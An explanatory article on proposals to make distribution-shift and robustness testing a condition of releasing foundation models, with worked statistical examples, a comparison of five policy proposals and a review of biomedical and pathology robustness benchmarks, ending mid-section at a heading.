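# Mandatory robustness and distribution-shift reporting before the release of foundation models

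## What distribution shift is and what a robustness report contains

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data that people can adapt or prompt to do many different tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford University introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021). Their examples included GPT-3, which produces text, and CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. Developers usually release such a model with its scores on standard benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or images for comparing models. They report much less about how it performs when the data, users or setting differ from those in development.

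Mandatory robustness reporting would require developers to test for such differences and publish the results as a condition of release. The requirement is a mandate if breaking it has a consequence, such as a rejected paper, a fine or exclusion from a market. If a journal or research community only expects the disclosure, it is a reporting norm.

### The distributions involved

In statistics, a distribution is the pattern behind a body of data, meaning which inputs occur, how often, and with which correct answers. Distribution shift is a difference in this pattern between the data used to develop a model and the data it receives in use.

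For foundation models, Bommasani and colleagues use three distributions. Developers first train the model on a large, unlabelled collection drawn from a pretraining distribution, $p_{\text{pre}}$. For a task $T$, someone then adapts the model with labelled examples from an in-distribution source, $p^{T}_{\text{ID}}$, and tests it on examples from a different, out-of-distribution source, $p^{T}_{\text{OOD}}$. Their example is a model that estimates poverty from satellite images. It learns general features from unlabelled images from around the world, learns the task from labelled examples in Nigeria, and is tested in Malawi, where labelled examples are scarce.

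The superscript $T$ matters for regulation because only $p_{\text{pre}}$ belongs to the foundation model itself. The other two distributions exist only after someone has chosen a task, a training sample and a place of use. The Nigerian poverty estimator therefore has a score in Malawi, but the underlying model has no out-of-distribution score until someone makes those choices. Malawi is also out-of-distribution only relative to the labelled Nigerian data. The pretraining collection may well include unlabelled pictures of Malawi, and an outsider who does not know what is in that collection cannot tell how new a test is to the model. If users only prompt the model and never train it on the task, it is not obvious what "in-distribution" should refer to.

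Robustness is how well a stated measure of performance holds up under a stated kind of change. A report should state both because robustness to one change is poor evidence of robustness to another. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of ten datasets with real-world shifts, cites earlier findings that image models can withstand artificial corruptions such as noise and still fail on a new dataset. It also cites a finding that a training method which improved performance on a standard image collection consistently reduced it on satellite pictures.

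### Kinds of shift

If $x$ is an input and $y$ is its correct answer, the probability of the pair is $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, which equals $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Distribution shifts are usually classified by which of these factors changes.

Changed inputs, or covariate shift, means that the distribution of inputs, $p(x)$, changes while the relationship between input and answer, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs that then has to classify cartoons of them. The correct label for a cartoon cat is still "cat", but the training data contained no images like it.

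Label shift, or changed prevalence, occurs when the frequency of each class, $p(y)$, changes but examples of each class look the same as before. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays taken in summer, when few patients have the disease, and used in winter, when many do.

New subgroups are easiest to see if we treat the data as a mixture. Koh and colleagues write the training distribution as $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where each $P_d$ is the data from one hospital, region or group of people and $q_d$ is its share. A shift can change the shares, so that a small group in training becomes a large one in use, or it can add a group whose share in training was zero. *Decision region analysis for generalizability of artificial intelligence models* describes a model that had to classify patients aged 70 or over, although its development data contained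 none.

Change over time can affect any of these factors. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a hypothetical model that learned to predict death from COVID-19 before there were vaccines. If used after vaccination became common, it would dangerously overestimate the risk. Here $p(y \mid x)$ has changed, because the same scan now indicates a different prognosis. *Drift Happens* (2026) uses the standard name for this, concept drift. In language models, it appears as outdated facts. In an example from *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a model trained before 2023 still places the footballer Lionel Messi at Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami.

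The main concern here is shifts that nobody intends, rather than deliberate manipulation. Bommasani and colleagues give an example of manipulation in which CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when a paper label reading "iPod" was stuck to it. An attacker looks for the input that does the most damage and can study a published test to get around it, so manipulation is as much a security issue as a reporting one.

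In practice, the unintended kinds of distribution shift occur together. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes a hypothetical prostate-cancer model whose developers trained it on scans of mostly younger patients from a high-resolution research scanner. Hospitals then use it on scans of older patients from ordinary scanners, so both image quality and anatomy change. Worse, if image quality and anatomy were correlated in the training data, the model may have learned to treat image quality as a sign of cancer.

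When a system performs worse after deployment, it can be hard to tell how much each cause contributed. *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs* reports that a system's F1 score fell from 0.831 to 0.653 at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam. F1 combines the share of abnormal films that a system catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Abnormal films made up 48.4% of the training set but 27.9% of the hospital's test set. The scanners were also partly different, rib and collarbone fractures were very rare in training, and the hospital's radiologists had clinical information that may have affected their labels.

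The difference in prevalence alone could explain much of that fall. Suppose the system had caught 83.5% of abnormal films and correctly cleared 83.5% of normal ones in both places. F1 would still have dropped from 0.83 to about 0.74, because there are more false alarms for every true one when the condition is rarer. In that case, about half of the decline would involve no loss of skill at telling normal films from abnormal ones. A reader could not tell this from the two F1 scores alone. Prevalence can also differ much more than this. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 27 of 103 cases were malignant at one site and 447 of 449 at another.

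### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model classifies patients as having pneumonia or not from their chest X-rays. At the hospital that developed it, the model is right for 92% of 1,000 test patients. At a new hospital, it is right for 78% of 200 patients. Of those 200, 41 are over 70, and the model is right for 25 of them (61%).

The model's accuracy drops 14 percentage points between hospitals, from 92% to 78%. It therefore gives 22 wrong answers in 100 instead of 8, nearly three times as many.

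How far can one trust the 78%? The standard error of a proportion $\hat p$ from $n$ independent cases is $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either way:

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.78 \times 0.22}{200}} \approx 0.057$$

That is 5.7 points, so the interval goes from about 72% to 84%. With 50 patients the margin would have been 11.5 points either way, and with 2,000 only 1.8. Three hospitals could therefore publish the same 78% with very different precision. The drop's margin of error combines those of both scores, so the drop is 14 points, give or take 6.

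Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends for this reason that developers of language models report the number of questions and the standard error beside every score. He also warns that the formula assumes independent cases. When several questions are about the same passage, a model's answers to them tend to be right or wrong together, and on one reading test the correct standard error was three times what the formula gave. Several X-rays from one patient would raise the same problem. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object that the simple interval is too narrow for small samples even when cases are independent. In their simulations with 100 cases, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. A model with 20 right answers out of 20 would get an interval of zero width, which is absurd. They recommend the Wilson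 interval, an adjusted formula that avoids this. For the 200 patients, the adjustment moves each end by only about half a point. For the 41 older patients, it gives roughly 46% to 74%, which is wide enough that "61%" on its own would mislead.

An interval of this kind measures only the chance variation in which 200 patients were sampled, so it can't show how the model would perform at a third hospital or with a different scanner.

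The 61% is the worst-group performance, the score on the subgroup of cases where the model does worst. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) computes it by taking the lowest of the groups' accuracies. This score is useful because an average can hide failures on particular groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) describes models that are highly accurate on average but consistently fail on atypical groups. On the WILDS dataset for recognising toxic online comments, Koh and colleagues measured 92.2% accuracy on average and 56.0% in the worst demographic group.

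The lowest group score is also easy to misread. If a hospital split its 200 patients into ten groups of 20, and the model's true accuracy were 78% in every group, the lowest of the ten scores would still average about 63% by chance. So a report should list all the groups with their sizes, and its authors should choose the groups before they look at the results.

The 14-point drop needs similar care, because the new hospital may see harder cases. If a model built there from the start would also manage only 80%, just 2 of the 14 points would be due to the shift. Koh and colleagues make this argument with pictures of wheat, in which the ears are harder to find where farmers sow more densely. They prefer to test two models on the same data, one that has seen the new setting in training and one that has not. For the wheat pictures, the models scored 63.3% and 49.6% respectively. This comparison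 requires plenty of labelled data from the new setting, which is often unavailable. Their figures for detecting tumours in tissue slides, 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at a new one, come from an easier comparison that uses different test data for each setting. They also chose datasets in which performance fell substantially and left out others with real shifts but no appreciable fall, so WILDS is evidence that large drops happen but not of how common they are.

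A small drop doesn't prove much either, since a model that scores 60% in one hospital and 59% in the next is stable but performs badly in both. *ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark for predicting how road users will move, therefore scores quality against a naive baseline separately from stability under the shift. Some research on image models uses effective robustness, which is the amount by which out-of-distribution accuracy exceeds what in-distribution accuracy would predict.

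### What a complete report states

The example needs six items before a stranger could interpret it. The entries again are invented.

| Item | Entry for the hospital example |
|---|---|
| Task | Marking adult chest X-rays as pneumonia or no pneumonia |
| Measure | Accuracy, overall and in the worst of the age groups |
| Shift | A new hospital with different scanners and older patients |
| Data source | 200 consecutive patients from one winter, none of them in the training data; labels from two radiologists |
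| Uncertainty | 78%, plus or minus 5.7 points; 61% of 41 patients over 70, interval 46% to 74% |
| Threshold | 75% overall, fixed before the test (or "none") |

The entry for the shift leaves the most room for choice, and a developer who may choose it freely can pick one that the model handles well. A robustness specification, which lists in advance the changes a model must withstand for a given task, would limit that choice. The threshold is also ambiguous, because whether a model passes depends on which number the rule applies to. The invented model's overall score meets the 75% threshold, but the lower end of the interval is 72%, and its score for patients over 70 falls 14 points short.

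### Three duties and three moments

A rule can require developers to test, to report, or to pass a threshold, and these are separate duties. Under a duty to test, the developer must run the model on the 200 patients but may keep the result on file or send it only to a regulator. A duty to report makes results public, whether good or bad. This is awkward if reporting is the only duty, because a developer who tested and found 61% must publish the figure, while one who never tested can comply by saying so. A duty to pass prevents the release of a model that misses the threshold, and can operate without any public disclosure. Somebody must justify the threshold, which is far harder for a model with a thousand possible uses than for one that reads chest X-rays.

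"Release" is just as ambiguous, because a model can leave its developer in several ways. In scientific publication, a paper describes the model and its results, and a journal or conference can refuse papers that lack the tests. In a release of weights, the developer lets others download the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can then copy and adapt the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In a product launch, customers start using the model through an application or a paid connection to the developer's servers.

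Bommasani and colleagues separate research on foundation models from their deployment. They would put warning labels on research models unfit for deployment, and want much more rigorous testing and auditing for deployed models that affect people's lives. They also observe that the effects of a specific system with specific users are easier to reason about than those of a foundation model that could end up in any number of systems. That favours detailed testing at a product's launch, when the task and the patients are known. But the company that launches the product may have built it on somebody else's model and know little about $p_{\text{pre}}$. Before releasing the weights, the model's developer knows the training data and has its last chance to hold the model back, but most of the tasks do not exist yet.

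A test at any of these moments also becomes outdated. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that for language models the shift can involve new dialects, laws or software tools, or a change in the rule for scoring answers, and compares the work to monitoring a system in motion rather than certifying a fixed one. The pneumonia model that passed in July would need another test by December, but a reporting duty that ends at release would not require it.

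## Proposals to require robustness tests before release

Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) proposed robustness reporting two years before the term "foundation model" appeared. *Tutorial*, their written summary of a conference session on why machine-learning systems fail, counts poor reporting as a separate cause of failure because it lets people use a model for something it was not built to do. Other researchers had recently proposed the model card, a structured document that states a model's intended use, evaluation results and limits. Saria and Subbaswamy wanted to add reliability criteria to such documents. Developers would state which likely shifts they had considered and report the results of yes-or-no checks on individual inputs. They would also supply certificates of robustness, which are mathematical bounds on a model's worst-case error when someone perturbs its inputs.

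Of these additions, only the statement about shifts is directly relevant when a pneumonia model moves to a new hospital, because a certificate against small perturbations doesn't show how the model will perform on images from a different scanner. But a developer could satisfy that requirement by writing "we considered older patients" without committing to test the model on them.

The tutorial does explain how to list the changes a model should withstand. The developer draws a graph of how the data arose, showing for example that age affects disease and that the hospital determines the scanner, and marks the parts that could differ elsewhere. The marked graph serves as an invariance specification, Saria and Subbaswamy's term for a statement of the changes that must not affect the model's predictions. This is close to a robustness specification, but it requires a known task, and the tutorial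 covered only models that classify or predict a quantity. Nobody could draw such a graph for every use of a general-purpose model. Saria and Subbaswamy also left open which items documentation should have to contain, and "who should decide and enforce such requirements".

### From a review board to an approval gate

By 2022, developers of foundation models had very different release policies. Meta favoured broadly open release, OpenAI gave the public access only through its own servers, and Google and DeepMind had published only papers about their largest models. That May, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms for the Release of Foundation Models* that developers should not set these policies independently. They proposed a review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. They defined "release" as access for outside researchers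 and did not consider products for the public.

Under the proposed procedure, a developer announces which models it will open to researchers, and a researcher applies with a study plan. At least three reviewers, one of them the developer, assess the plan. The board makes a recommendation, but the developer decides, and the wider community would know if it overruled the board.

The board therefore judges researchers' plans, not a model's test results. Liang and colleagues say that before access widens to the general public, some time should pass for analysis and the model "should pass a certain safety standard". This standard is their only condition on the model itself, and they don't define it or say who would apply it. Their proposal would help with robustness mainly by letting outsiders run tests that the developer had not thought of or had not wanted to run.

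The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) recommends a "pre-market approval gate", where a regulator could refuse approval just before a foundation model becomes widely available to businesses and consumers. The institute, a British research body focused on data and AI, interviewed 20 experts and modeled its proposal on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves drugs and medical devices. The developer would have to submit its own tests and audits and third-party audits. It could add results from a sandbox, which is small-scale use under real but controlled conditions. High-risk uses would face an additional gate. The developer would bear the burden of proof, so a regulator who was unsure could withhold approval without first showing that the model was dangerous.

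The institute wants thresholds only after regulators agree on standards and benchmarks. Until then, the pre-release review would rely on transparency and exploratory evidence, so in practice officials would judge models case by case.

None of the sixteen recommendations in *Safe before sale* mentions distribution shift. The idea appears in an illustration of how the FDA works, where the developers of hypothetical vein-finding software test it in 15 facilities with 50 patients each, aiming for 98% accuracy. The FDA and a developer can agree on test sites that match the places where people will use the device, so this is effectively a distribution-shift test. It is rather weak for any single site, because a facility where the true accuracy was 94% would still score at least 98% on 50 patients about a fifth of the time. A foundation model has no comparable list of future sites, and *Safe before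 sale* does not propose a substitute.

### Proposals that name the shift

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, a survey of AI governance, are more specific about what to measure. They write that robustness benchmarks can inform "industrial entry standards" for high-risk applications by specifying worst-group performance, tolerance of corruption such as noise or blur, and a limit on how much performance a model may lose out of distribution. They also want model cards, or the longer system cards that developers publish for major models, to disclose the conditions a model supports, its known failures, and the changes in data that should trigger a new evaluation.

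"Can inform" is a weak demand, and the passage gives no figures, names no authority to set them and specifies no penalty. Figures would be hard to choose, as the survey's review of image benchmarks illustrates. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of a standard set of test photographs, accuracy fell by roughly 11–14%. On ObjectNet, a test set with deliberately varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints, it fell by 40–45 percentage points. If a standard allowed a loss of 20 points, a typical model would pass on ImageNetV2 and fail badly on ObjectNet, so the choice of test would largely determine whether a model passed.

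*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) contains the most developed proposal. It discusses distribution shift by name and proposes a "Validity Case", a reasoned account of the evidence that an institution must have before it relies on an AI system's output in a consequential decision about a person, such as whether to hire them. The provider supplies evidence of the system's capabilities and known limitations. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, must justify applying that evidence to its own population and workflow. A designated assessor then examines whether the evidence supports the claimed use. The case must state its limits, including which populations, languages and model versions it covers.

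The consequences depend on what the assessor finds. If a claim has no defensible meaning, the institution must reformulate or withdraw it. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution must gather more, narrow the use or hold off. Evidence that supports a bounded use permits only that use, and evidence that contradicts the claim leads to suspension and a review of past decisions. The hypothetical pneumonia model, which was right for 61% of patients over 70, might therefore be permitted for younger patients only, a more useful result than a pass or a fail. However, the duty begins when an institution relies on an output, so a developer could release a foundation model without a Validity Case.

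| | Saria and Subbaswamy | Liang and colleagues | Ada Lovelace Institute | Jiang and colleagues | Mukundan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| Trigger | Documenting a model | Opening a model to researchers, later to the public | Making a model widely available; again for high-risk uses | Entry into high-risk applications | Relying on an output in a consequential decision |
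| What to test | Shifts considered, certificates, checks on single inputs | Not specified | Safety and market readiness; shift not named | Worst group, corruption, out-of-distribution loss | Whether the evidence fits the intended people and setting |
| Who tests | Developer | Not specified | Developer and third-party auditors | Not specified | Provider and deployer; an assessor reviews |
| Who sees the result | Readers of the documentation | Not specified | Regulator | Readers of the model card or system card | Assessor; affected people get reasons and a review |
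| Threshold | None | "A certain safety standard" | Once standards exist | Yes, but no figures | Set for each claim |
| After a failure | Not specified | Access does not widen | No approval | Not specified | More evidence, narrower use, withdrawal or suspension |

None of these five texts explicitly makes a distribution-shift test a condition of releasing a foundation model. Liang and colleagues and the Ada Lovelace Institute would put a condition on release but don't mention shift. The other three mention shift but attach the duty to documentation or to a particular use. Five texts are too few to show how common the demand is, and proposals for a single field can be more exact, as one for biomedical models is. Still, the combination is not obvious even to people who favour strict rules, probably because a shift test needs a task and the tasks aren't yet known at release.

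### Does the argument for compulsion work?

Supporters of a legal duty argue that a weakness in one foundation model spreads widely because the model feeds many products. In their view, buyers can't test the model themselves, and the developer, who can, gains by reporting only favourable results. They conclude that the law should require the developer to test the model and publish what it finds.

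Many products are built on one foundation model, almost by definition, and the Ada Lovelace Institute warns of a single point of failure. How much this supports a duty on the developer depends on where a weakness comes from. If the pretraining data contained very little of some dialect, products built on the model are likely to share the weakness, and one test by the developer would save hundreds of buyers from having to find it themselves. But an X-ray product may fail at a particular hospital because of the labelled examples used to adapt the model, or because of that hospital's scanners. The institute accepts this distinction and would regulate risks that cut across contexts at the level of the foundation model, leaving context-dependent risks to the regulators of each field. It also notes that unequal effects on different groups may not be identifiable until a product's intended use is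 clear. The developer's share of the work before release therefore looks fairly narrow. It would consist of tests across, for example, languages, dialects, periods and image quality, and an account of what the training data covered.

Buyers can do more of their own testing than the argument assumes. Before relying on a product, a hospital can run it on 200 past X-rays from its own patients, which the developer does not have. Mukundan and colleagues assume this when they make the deployer responsible for local evidence. But a clinic with only 50 labelled cases would get a very imprecise score. Buyers also cannot see whether their test images were in the pretraining data, and cannot practically test every model on the market. The people harmed by a wrong diagnosis are usually not the buyers. These limits make a good case for forcing developers to disclose information that only they have, but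 a weaker one for requiring them to run a complete set of tests, because access for independent researchers, as Liang and colleagues proposed, would provide some of the missing evidence.

A developer can report results selectively without being dishonest. Suppose it tests its model at ten hospitals with 200 patients each, and the true accuracy is 78% at every one. On average, the best of the ten scores will be a little over 82% by chance alone. If the developer publishes only that score, the figure is accurate but misleading. The effect is larger when the model's true accuracy differs between hospitals.

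There is less direct evidence that developers behave this way. Liang and colleagues write that strong economic incentives to move quickly lead organisations to underinvest in responsible AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute asserts that self-assessments and audits by contractors have "consistently proven to be lower quality" than accredited third-party or governmental audits. The studies it cites mostly concern auditing in other sectors, so they support a suspicion about AI developers but don't measure what developers do.

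Competition might also correct the problem if buyers knew which results to ask for and could compare them. If they then took silence as a bad sign, the developer with the best results would publish them, the second-best would have to follow, and eventually only the worst would stay quiet. But when each developer picks its own distribution shift, hospitals and measure, buyers can infer little from a missing result. A rule that only set a common test and reporting format could therefore achieve much of what a stricter one would, provided it required developers to run the test as well as report the results.

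Even if all three premises hold, they give much stronger support to a duty to test and report than to a duty to pass. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition on the robustness of mathematical reasoning models, calls it "intractable" to determine a model's robustness across all possible shifts, so its organisers test a pre-defined set. A regulator would also have to choose a set of shifts and justify the choice. Mukundan and colleagues hold that no universal accuracy threshold establishes validity, because the evidence required depends on how severe errors are, whom they affect and whether they can be reversed. Assessing robustness under the EU's AI Act raises the same difficulty, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) looks for context-sensitive standards for doing so.

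A fixed pass mark also changes what developers optimise. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that when a score becomes the target, models and developers may specialise to the way the score is calculated. For example, if the test hospitals are published and developers add scans from them to their training data, the test may no longer measure performance under a shift. Scores would rise, but performance at other hospitals may not improve. Keeping the test data secret would slow this down but make the result harder for outsiders to check.

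Mandatory testing would also cost money, and the expense would be hardest on small developers. The Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that a multi-stage clinical trial can cost tens of millions of dollars, which only large companies can afford, and that similar rules could entrench the largest AI developers. It suggests giving small firms extra help, as the European Medicines Agency does. The agency's approval rate for small and medium-sized applicants rose from 40% in 2016 to 89% in 2020, though the institute claims only that the support contributed. The comparison with clinical trials probably overstates the burden of a robustness report, because trials require recruiting and following patients, whereas many distribution-shift tests can use existing records. The main expense would be obtaining labels from enough different places, and a public body could pay for those once and let every developer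 use them.

### Voluntary norms and testing after release

The case for voluntary norms is strongest when nobody yet knows what a good test looks like, as was true in 2022. Liang and colleagues expected models to be unrecognisable within five years and wanted a process that could adapt. The board they proposed would decide about one researcher, one model and one form of access at a time, and general norms would emerge from those decisions. They thought it much easier to weigh benefits and risks in a concrete case than in the abstract. A community can also revise voluntary norms without waiting for a legislature.

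A developer with bad results has the most reason to ignore the norm, and the board's rules would allow it to. Public disapproval would be the only sanction. As a precedent, the Ada Lovelace Institute cites the early American drug industry, which pledged to regulate itself. The FDA gained its powers in response to severe harm. That history shows that voluntary promises can fail, although foundation models, unlike drugs, have no defined use.

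The two camps are closer in practice than they appear. The institute would begin with light approval requirements and strong transparency so that regulators can learn what to ask for, and the review board was meant to produce the same kind of knowledge. They disagree mainly about whether anyone other than the developer may refuse a release. It would be reasonable to let norms develop about which tests are informative and then make those tests compulsory, but someone has to decide when to move to the second stage, and developers have little reason to hurry that decision.

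Another advantage of testing after release is that it measures what actually happens. Mukundan and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. Participants with a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than participants who used their usual resources, even though the models did well when researchers tested them alone. Users left out information or did not follow good advice, and the models misread some of what users told them. Testing the models alone would have missed these problems, however many dialects or hospitals the tests covered. The experiment took place under controlled conditions, so a developer could run a similar one before release, but only if it already knew the product's users and purpose.

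Companies can also manipulate single checks. The Ada Lovelace Institute cites Volkswagen, which installed software in its cars to defeat emissions tests. It cites aviation as a more hopeful example, because a system of monitoring and documenting incidents helped reduce the risk of death by 83% between 1998 and 2008, while traffic grew by 5% a year. Other things presumably improved in those years too, but aviation does show that an industry can routinely report its failures and keep growing.

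Monitoring a model is difficult because its errors, unlike a plane crash, may not be obvious. A hospital may not notice a missed pneumonia, and it cannot calculate accuracy until someone establishes the correct diagnosis. Saria and Subbaswamy describe a partial solution, a score for how far to trust each output. The score depends on whether the new case resembles the training examples and whether the model was accurate on the closest ones. The system can then reject outputs with low scores. However, the method requires access to the training data, which a company building on another developer's model may lack.

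How much testing after release can achieve also depends on how the model is released. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can correct or withdraw it when monitoring reveals a problem, so a modest test before launch may be enough. A developer that publishes the weights can do neither, so the argument for compulsory tests before release is strongest for published weights, even though their developers know least about who will use the model. Some of these developers are also small organisations, for which the cost of a mandate would matter most.

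## Biomedical foundation models: what developers test and what independent tests find

Biomedical foundation models learn from medical images, patient records or biomedical text, and hospitals and companies adapt them to tasks such as detecting tumours or drafting radiology reports. Doctors already know many of the ways patients and equipment differ between hospitals, so robustness tests should be easier to design for these models than for a general-purpose chatbot. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) examined over 50 of these models and found that about 31.4% had no robustness assessment.

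The most common evidence of robustness was consistent performance across several datasets, reported for 33.3% of the models. Only 9.8% had results on data from external sites, 5.9% on shifted data and 3.9% on synthetic data. These percentages fit a total of 51 models, in which case the counts would be 17, five, three and two, with 16 models not assessed. Some models had more than one kind of test.

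The survey covers what developers published, so some of the 16 may have tested their models privately. That makes little difference to a hospital choosing between the models. The 9.8% figure is probably more worrying, because external validation, which means testing on patients from sites or periods not used to build the model, comes closest to what happens when a hospital buys a product.

### Why similar scores on several datasets prove little

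Xian and colleagues call consistent performance across datasets a convenient proxy for robustness, but object that the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown. Suppose a chest X-ray model scores 85%, 84% and 86% on three public collections. If all three came from the same make of scanner, the scores don't show how the model performs on other makes. If the second collection had worse images but easier cases, the model may have lost six points to the images and gained five from the cases, but the scores would show only a one-point drop. The third collection may have been in the pretraining data, which could inflate its score.

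The diversity of a test set is hard to judge from outside. The Cancer Genome Atlas, one of the largest public collections of tissue slides, has specimens from more than 140 institutions. However, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that a central programme digitised them, and that each source-site code stands for one institution and one cancer type. A model can therefore use traces of the site as a clue to the disease. Two test sets drawn from the atlas would share this weakness, so their scores could agree closely even if the model relied on those traces.

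### A specification for each task

Xian and colleagues propose giving each task its own robustness specification, built from "priorities", the failures people most expect in practice. They borrow the idea from software engineering, where testers who cannot run every test run the important ones first. Each entry should link a mechanism that degrades the data to the performance measure that needs protection.

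Machine-learning researchers more often use threat-based tests. The tester sets a maximum distance from a real example and searches within it for the input that most harms the model's performance. For text, the distance may be edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn one text into another. For images, it may be Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. A fixed bound allows mathematical guarantees, but distance is a poor guide to clinical importance. Deleting one letter turns "5 mg" into "5 g", a thousandfold overdose, while a harmless paraphrase can change forty characters. Xian and colleagues add that the inputs this search finds are not guaranteed to resemble real ones. They propose instead testing text models with typos and distracting medical details, and image models with common scanner faults. Some of these inputs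 would also fall within a small distance bound, so the two approaches overlap.

They give two example specifications, one for a pharmacy chatbot that handles over-the-counter medicines and one for a copilot that drafts radiology reports from magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans. The MRI specification has ten items, including conversations of up to 15 turns, scanners from the top four vendors, common imaging artifacts, paraphrased instructions and images that are not MRI scans.

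The items have no sample sizes or pass marks. The table below shows two of them as tests, using illustrative numbers that the article does not propose.

| Listed item | Illustrative test | Illustrative pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners from the top four vendors | 200 scans from each vendor, none of them in the training data; two radiologists check every draft report for serious errors | For every vendor, the lower end of the 95% interval for error-free reports is at least 85% |
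| Common imaging artifacts, with permission to refuse if quality is too low | 200 clear scans, then the same scans with simulated patient movement, once mild enough to read and once too severe | Mild: error-free reports fall by at most 5 points, with refusals counted as failures. Severe: the copilot refuses at least 95% |

The second test uses the same scans each time, so differences in difficulty between patients cannot explain a drop. It also has to count refusals on readable scans as failures, or a copilot could pass by refusing every slightly blurred scan.

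The first test is stricter than its 85% threshold suggests. With 200 scans per vendor, the lower end of the Wilson interval reaches 85% only if at least 180 reports (90%) are error-free for every vendor. A copilot with a true error-free rate of 92% for all four vendors would still have about a 40% chance of falling short for at least one of them. Using 800 scans per vendor would make such a failure very unlikely, but would give the radiologists four times as much work. If a specification doesn't set sample sizes, the developer decides how many scans to use.

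The MRI list also omits patients' age and sex and how common a disease is, although Xian and colleagues discuss both kinds of shift elsewhere in the article and recommend worst-subgroup accuracy as a measure for diagnostic tools in their supplement. A copilot could satisfy all ten items and still do badly on patients over 70. These gaps don't defeat the proposal, since someone can add the missing items, but they do show that the quality of a specification is limited by what its writers know.

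Xian and colleagues write of "mandating" specifications by task and biomedical domain. They argue that existing rules, including the EU's AI Act, lack the detail to guide tests for particular applications. They want the research community to endorse the specifications, which would then inform regulators' risk thresholds. They don't say who would enforce the mandate or what would happen to a developer who ignored it.

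### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

A large test in pathology covers a change of hospital, a shift that almost any medical specification would include. Laboratories cut tissue into thin slices, stain them with dyes and scan them, and each laboratory does this slightly differently. A pathology foundation model converts a small patch of each scan into a list of numbers, called a representation. A product maker can then train a simple classifier on those numbers, for example to recognise tumours.

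Kömen, de Jong, Hense and colleagues tested 20 widely used pathology models and found robustness deficits in all of them (*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, *Nature Communications*, June 2026). Their benchmark, PathoROB, combines four datasets with around 100,000 image patches from 34 medical centres and 28 biological classes, according to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute where some of the researchers work. They could identify the hospital an image came from with 88–98% accuracy using only a model's representations.

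A model that encodes the hospital is not necessarily a bad one, because the classifier may ignore that information. What matters is whether the hospital or the biology has more influence on which patches the model treats as similar. PathoROB measures this with a robustness index. For each patch, the researchers find its nearest neighbours, meaning the patches with the most similar representations, and leave out any from the same slide. They then count two kinds of neighbour. Let $SO$ be the number with the same biological class but from another hospital, and $OS$ the number with another class but from the same hospital. Summed over all patches, the index is

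$$\text{RI} = \frac{SO}{SO + OS}$$

In an invented example, a tumour patch from hospital A has 11 neighbours. Five are tumour patches from A, which the index ignores because either the tissue or the hospital could explain the similarity. Four are tumour patches from other hospitals and two are normal patches from A, so this patch alone would give 4/6, or about 0.67. An index of 1 means that all the counted neighbours have the same tissue type but come from other hospitals, and 0 means that they all come from the same hospital but have a different tissue type.

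*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (Ebbert and Della Corte, 2025) cites an earlier version of the study, which reported scores from 0.463 to 0.877 and a correlation of 0.692 between the size of a model's training data and its robustness. Those scores don't show the large differences between datasets. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) tested 20 pathology models and DINOv2-B, a model for ordinary photographs, on the PathoROB data. The following results are for Camelyon, a set of 20,400 patches of tumour and normal tissue, with accuracies averaged over the classes.

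| Model | Tumour or normal | Which hospital | Robustness index | Patches that count towards the index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3% | 92.7% | 0.842 | 38.3% |
| Virchow2 | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.806 | 31.4% |
| UNI2-h | 98.6% | 98.6% | 0.515 | 13.0% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 97.9% | 99.0% | 0.375 | 14.4% |
| Phikon-v2 | 95.4% | 99.9% | 0.019 | 16.9% |
| DINOv2-B (photographs) | 91.9% | 91.2% | 0.561 | 68.0% |

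A buyer who saw only the first column would think these models were much alike. Phikon-v2 recognises tumours with 95.4% accuracy, but among the nearest neighbours that share either a patch's tissue type or its hospital, but not both, about 98 in 100 share the hospital. Its accuracy stays high because most of a patch's nearest neighbours share both, and the test includes patches from the same hospitals. The index alone would also mislead a buyer, because the photograph model scores better on it than 12 of the 20 pathology models but is worse than all of them at recognising tumours.

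#### From representations to wrong diagnoses

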